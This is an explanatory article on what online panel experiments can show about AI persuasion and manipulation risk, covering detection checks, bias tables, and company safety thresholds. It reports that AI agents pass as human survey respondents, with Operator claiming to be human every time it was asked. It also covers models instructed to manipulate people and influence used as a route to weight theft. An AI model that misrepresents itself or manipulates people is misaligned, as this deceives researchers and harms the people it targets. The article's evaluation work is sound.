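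Every agent failed at least one detection check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from the 3,242 human participants better than timing or ratings did. This is somewhat reassuring for persuasion studies, which collect a lot of writing, but the researchers had not tuned any of the agents to write like people. The result also means that the ratings researchers use to calculate persuasive effects would be of little help in identifying agents.

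Rilla and colleagues accept that agents are still uncommon on most platforms. They dispute that cost will keep them uncommon, but have not shown that running agents at scale would be profitable. Persuasion studies could be attractive targets, because a long session pays more than a short survey and running an agent for longer costs its owner very little.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. It measured chatbot use by people who volunteered their histories, so it can't show how many accounts AI agents operate.

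### What agents could do to a persuasion estimate

At least one AI persuasion study already screens for agents. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), which tested whether warnings about a chatbot's political bias made it less persuasive, excluded respondents who said they were an AI or who finished an optional programming task in under seven seconds. Asking respondents whether they are an AI is unlikely to catch many agents, since Operator claimed to be human every time Martherus and colleagues' survey asked. The programming task came at the end of the survey, so excluding people based on it could introduce post-treatment bias, though few people could write the code that quickly.

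Researchers can also calculate how much their conclusion depends on the number of agents, a sensitivity analysis that *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends. The next table does this for the levers study's average effect of 9.4 points. Each cell gives the effect on people that would produce this measured effect. The last column assumes that every agent in one group gives a rating of 0 and every agent in the other gives 100.

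| Share of agents | If agents move 24.4 points more than people | If agents don't move | With the most extreme agents possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 to 10.5 |
| 6% | 7.9 | 10.0 | 3.6 to 16.4 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 10.4 | −0.7 to 21.6 |
| 16% | 5.5 | 11.2 | −7.9 to 30.2 |

If the estimate of 1% or less is right for Prolific, agents cannot have changed the levers study's average by much more than a point, however they answered. The study also finished collecting data in May 2025. Operator was new that spring, and Martherus and colleagues sometimes had to help it past a question. Studies from 2026 onwards are less protected by the limits of early agents. If agents made up 10% of a sample, researchers could not rule out a zero effect without knowing something about how agents respond to persuasion.

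## Which claims about persuasion risk panel results can support

Policymakers learn about panel results mainly from documents that summarise them, including international reviews, government reports and the safety reports companies publish with new models. These documents use the results to support several kinds of claim, and a bias that hardly matters for one kind can undermine another.

### How panel results enter risk assessments

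The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, lists seven experiments in the main table of its section on influence and manipulation. The largest, the levers study, recruited on Prolific and accounts for about two-thirds of the participants listed, or about half if each person counts only once. The table gives its effect as 12 points, which is close to the result for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.76) but well above the study's average of 9.4. The table doesn't list where participants were recruited, so readers can't tell how many of the seven experiments used the same panel.

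The report concludes from this and other research that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. It also notes that evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce and that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. In real life, people also have more to lose by being wrong and may hear competing views. The report warns policymakers that evaluations may overestimate or underestimate persuasive effects.

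The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems and runs panel experiments. It presents the levers study as its own work, and its researchers helped run the petition studies and the contest with human experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of its tests to give governments, industry and the public a shared picture of what AI can do. In the contest paper, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the most advanced AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversation. In the petition paper, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that paying participants gave them a "degree of captive attention" that may be hard to obtain elsewhere.

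Google DeepMind uses panel results to help decide whether to release a model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the ways people could misuse the company's models. For each risk, the company sets a "Critical Capability Level", the level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. An alert threshold warns that a model may be approaching that level.

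Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 UK participants from Prolific. Some talked with a model that researchers had told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. The results were not close to the alert threshold. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other risk, and judged it acceptable to release. It calls both the manipulation level and its assessment exploratory.

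Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that this version also stayed below the threshold. Its largest effect on beliefs, compared with material not generated by AI, was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes its research on harmful manipulation as the foundation for these tests. In the main study, Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online experiment is removed from real settings and involves no real harm. They tested only text conversations between a model and one person.

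The commentary *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that readers should be able to reconstruct the main steps from a test to the final judgement about risk. Its main example is the persuasion section of OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card. Those steps are hard to reconstruct from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which does not describe the sample for its manipulation test or give the value of the alert threshold.

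The next table sorts examples from these documents into four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Conversations with AI move opinions on policy by 12 points | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Comparison | AI beats elite debaters by 4.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Trend | Each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.8 points | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
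| Ceiling | Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the alert threshold for manipulation | Google DeepMind |

### Levels

A level claim states how far AI moves people's opinions. It is the type of claim most exposed to bias, because any error in the measured effect changes it by the same amount. Demand effects can add a few points and inattentive participants can subtract a few, and researchers rarely know the size of either error in a particular study.

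The measured level of persuasion also depends on what the researchers chose to test. The levers study's average was 9.4 points, but its most persuasive setup produced 15.9. The study supports the claim that paid British volunteers moved their ratings by about 9 points on average straight after a conversation, but not the broader claim that chatbots move the British public by that much.

Panels give stronger support for the claim that the effect is greater than zero than for its exact size. Biases of the usual size could turn a 9-point effect into 6 or 12 points, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

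The odds ratio in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card is a relative measure, so it doesn't show what share of people changed their beliefs. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. To convert the ratio into a percentage-point difference, a reader has to know what share of people changed their beliefs without the AI. The table shows what a ratio of 3.6 would mean in three invented cases.

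| Changed their belief without AI | Changed it after talking with AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 |
| 20% | 47% | 27 |
| 50% | 78% | 28 |

### Comparisons

Panel results better support claims that one model or method is more persuasive than another, because both sides of the comparison share many of the same biases. Suppose a study measures an effect of 10 points for chatbot A and 7 for chatbot B. The next table shows how different corrections change the comparison.

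| Correction | A | B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Remove a 2-point demand effect from each | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Reverse a uniform 10% attenuation | 11.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 1.43 |
| Remove the demand effect, then reverse the attenuation | 8.9 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

A demand effect that is equal for A and B distorts the ratio of their measured effects but not the difference, while uniform attenuation shrinks the difference and leaves the ratio unchanged. The headline claim that A is "43% more persuasive" is therefore less secure than the finding that A is more persuasive than B, which holds under every correction in the table.

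The ranking can reverse if the bias differs between the two chatbots. Suppose the measured effects are 10 points for A and 7 for B. A argues so bluntly that everyone sees what the researchers want, which adds 5 points to its measured effect. B is subtler, and its demand effect is only 1 point. The true effects are then 5 points for A and 6 for B, so B is more persuasive even though A had the larger measured effect. The ranking reverses only if A's bias exceeds B's by more than the measured gap of 3 points.

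Demand effects are unlikely to explain AI's lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters. The AI and the debaters used the same platform, argued about the same issues and had the same aim, so any wish among participants to please the researchers should have been similar for both. To explain the whole lead, that wish would have to add 4.6 points more to the measured effect of conversations with AI than to that of conversations with debaters.

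Paying participants for their attention is a more serious concern for this comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI wrote 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, so the full lead may depend on people reading long replies. Participants took about as many turns whether the replies were long or short, so length did not drive them away. But they were paid, and someone scrolling on a phone might stop at the second paragraph. If so, the panel results would overstate the lead of an AI that writes at length.

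The size of the lead also depends on the participants and the issue. It was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) but only 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th percentile), partly because the second group had less room to increase its agreement. Across the ten policy issues, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. AI was ahead in every case, so a different mix of people or issues would probably change the size of its lead but not reverse it.

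The ranking of persuasion methods can also change with the outcome measured. In the petition studies, the prompt to use facts was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at winning signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned. Across the 15 versions of the AI in Study 1, their average answer was strongly correlated with the effect on support for the petition (0.87) but not with the effect on signing it (−0.15). A claim that one method is "more persuasive" therefore needs to specify which outcome was measured.

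A comparison with material not generated by AI also depends on the quality of that material. Akbulut and colleagues found that AI had its smallest advantage on health, where the flashcards were unusually effective. The health cards showed invented reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views. Participants may have found the reviews more appealing. People who already leaned towards the recommended supplement, or had no preference, were less likely to become more favourable after talking with an AI that was not instructed to manipulate them than after reading the health cards. A company will report a smaller risk for the same model if the comparison material is stronger.

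### Trends

A trend claim compares measurements made at different times, and the panel may have changed between them as well as the models. Members gain experience, new people join, and quality checks become more or less effective. Two invented examples show how this can mislead, and both assume that some respondents show no effect.

| | Effect on those who respond | Share who respond | Measured effect |
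|---|---|---|---|
| First example, year 1 | 10 | 80% | 8.0 |
| First example, year 2 | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Second example, year 1 | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Second example, year 2 | 12 | 75% | 9.0 |

In the first example, AI appears to have become 19% more persuasive only because the panel improved. In the second, AI has become 20% more persuasive, but a rise in careless or automated responses hides the increase.

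Switching suppliers can have an even larger effect, and MTurk's closure has forced researchers who started a series there to switch. Based on Douglas and colleagues' figures, moving from MTurk to Prolific could more than double the measured effect of the same message, because more participants would take it in.

Researchers can help separate changes in models from changes in participants by retesting an old model whenever they test a new one, and randomly assigning people from the same sample to the two models. If the old model's effect has risen since its first test, the panel or the public has changed. A fall could have the same cause. For instance, people may have become more sceptical of chatbots, which would be a real change in the public but not in the model. This design replaces the trend with a series of comparisons between models, which panel results support better.

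Changes in the panel are less likely to distort the relationship between training computation and persuasion, because it comes from 17 models tested within one project. The *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in computation is slightly higher than the levers study's overall estimate of 1.59. The next tenfold increase may not have the same effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risks could rise sharply through new training methods and growing dependence on AI, or level off because of the complications of real life.

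A study that detects no change in persuasion between two models may have missed a real one. Google DeepMind's study had 421 people in the AI condition. If 40% of those who talked with each model changed their beliefs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would be about 7 percentage points with 421 people per model. It would be about 9 points if the two models shared the 421. The study could easily have missed an increase from 40% to 45%. Several increases of this size in a row could add up to a large one without any single test detecting a change.

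This matters because Google DeepMind relies on each regular test to cover the period until the next one. Under its "safety buffer", the company assumes that if a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, models developed before the next test won't reach the critical level. That assumption is only as reliable as the company's estimate of how fast the ability is growing.

### Ceilings

A ceiling claim is that AI cannot yet persuade people more than a certain amount. Panels support this kind of claim least, because it covers conditions that the researchers didn't test. Google DeepMind found that both models clearly changed beliefs. Its further conclusion, that the effect was too small for the model to have reached the critical level, is a ceiling claim.

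Three things that could make manipulation dangerous are largely missing from panel studies:

- **Vulnerable people.** Someone who is lonely, ill or in debt may react much more strongly than the average volunteer, and is a more likely target.
- **High stakes.** Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which no ethical study can do.
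- **Long contact.** Participants usually have a single short conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent research suggests that people find AI more persuasive when they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways.

*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats "relationship-seeking" as a capability separate from persuasion and deception. It also describes influence over people as a possible route to other harms, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A test on volunteers discussing public policy provides little evidence about whether an AI could win over an employee who guards those weights.

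An invented example shows how an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose that a chatbot moves 2% of people by 40 points and everyone else by 1 point. The average effect is

0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.78

With 200 people per group, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups is about 2.9 points. Nearly four in five such studies would find no significant effect. The AI group would contain about four of the vulnerable people, too few to study separately even if the researchers knew who they were.

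A null result should still reduce concern a little. How much depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to produce the same result. Suppose that, before a test, there is a 20% chance that a model could seriously harm vulnerable users over several months. A harmless model would produce a null result on a panel 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would do so 60% of the time, because the panel leaves out most of what makes it dangerous. (These numbers are also invented.) After a null result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

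(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 14%

The test reduces the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 14%. If a better test missed only 10% of dangerous models, a null result would reduce that probability from 20% to about 3%.

Estimated ceilings also depend on how hard the researchers try to make the model persuasive. If the levers study had tested only average setups, its estimate would have been far too low. Google DeepMind gave its model instructions and manipulative techniques, but a determined attacker could go further and train a model on records of which replies had changed people's minds.

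Results from one country may not apply in another. The Gemini 3 Pro test used only British participants. When Akbulut and colleagues later compared the UK, the US and India, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed significant differences. For example, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views on health and public policy, but more likely to commit to action or spend money. Some of these differences may come from differences in who joins online panels in each country.

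A null result is better evidence for a narrower claim. If a chatbot can't persuade people who are paid to read its messages, it probably won't persuade similar people who are free to ignore them. This holds only if the participants were paying attention and knowing they were in a study didn't make them resist. A precise null result that met these conditions would be reassuring about brief chats with ordinary adults on everyday political issues.

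### The case for panels

Akbulut and colleagues argue that automated benchmarks and simulated users, the main alternatives to testing on people, are not enough. Successful manipulation requires changing a person's mind, so a test without people can measure only attempts.

Their results support this argument. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs and behaviour on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Simulated conversations also contained manipulative techniques more often than conversations with real participants. Counting techniques would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's influence on people.

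Random assignment is the other main argument for panels. Outside an experiment, people who talk politics with a chatbot differ from those who don't, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the conversation. Even critics such as Wardle and colleagues call randomised experiments an essential part of the research.

Panels also let researchers repeat an experiment at a scale that rules out many chance explanations. Coppock and colleagues showed that treatment effects on paid panels often resemble those in representative samples. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, counting coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. A smaller study could not have ruled out that a few exceptional people were as persuasive as the AI.

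Outcomes that involve real money or real petition signatures partly address the objection that survey answers have no consequences for participants. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that the AI's effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of methods such as in-person canvassing. The reviewed studies varied a great deal, so the comparison is rough.

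### The case against them

The strongest practical objection, from Chen and colleagues, is that panels skip the hardest part of persuasion, getting people to talk to the chatbot at all. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that exposure and engagement may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of persuasive technique does. The objection weighs heavily against using panel results as forecasts, but it has less force for people who already talk to a chatbot every day.

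Wardle and colleagues object that these experiments treat a conversation as a stimulus that produces a response, and overlook how participants understand the chatbot. One participant may believe that it draws on all available knowledge, while another assumes it is politically biased and dismisses it before it makes an argument. Researchers who average over both can credit the chatbot's arguments when the effect came from participants' trust in the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues propose asking participants about these beliefs before the conversation and studying the transcripts closely. Their criticism casts more doubt on explanations of why AI persuades people than on the finding that it does.

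Westwood's objection concerns future panel studies. If AI agents can pass as participants, a large sample no longer guarantees reliable results. Current estimates suggest that agents are rare on Prolific, so for now the objection is a reason to keep checking for them rather than to discard the results.

Evidence from outside panels is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. It also cites investigations by AI companies that found little evidence that people widely shared content from AI-powered influence operations. The difference may be partly due to exposure, since companies have to deal with the complaints they receive, while people don't have to share the posts they see.
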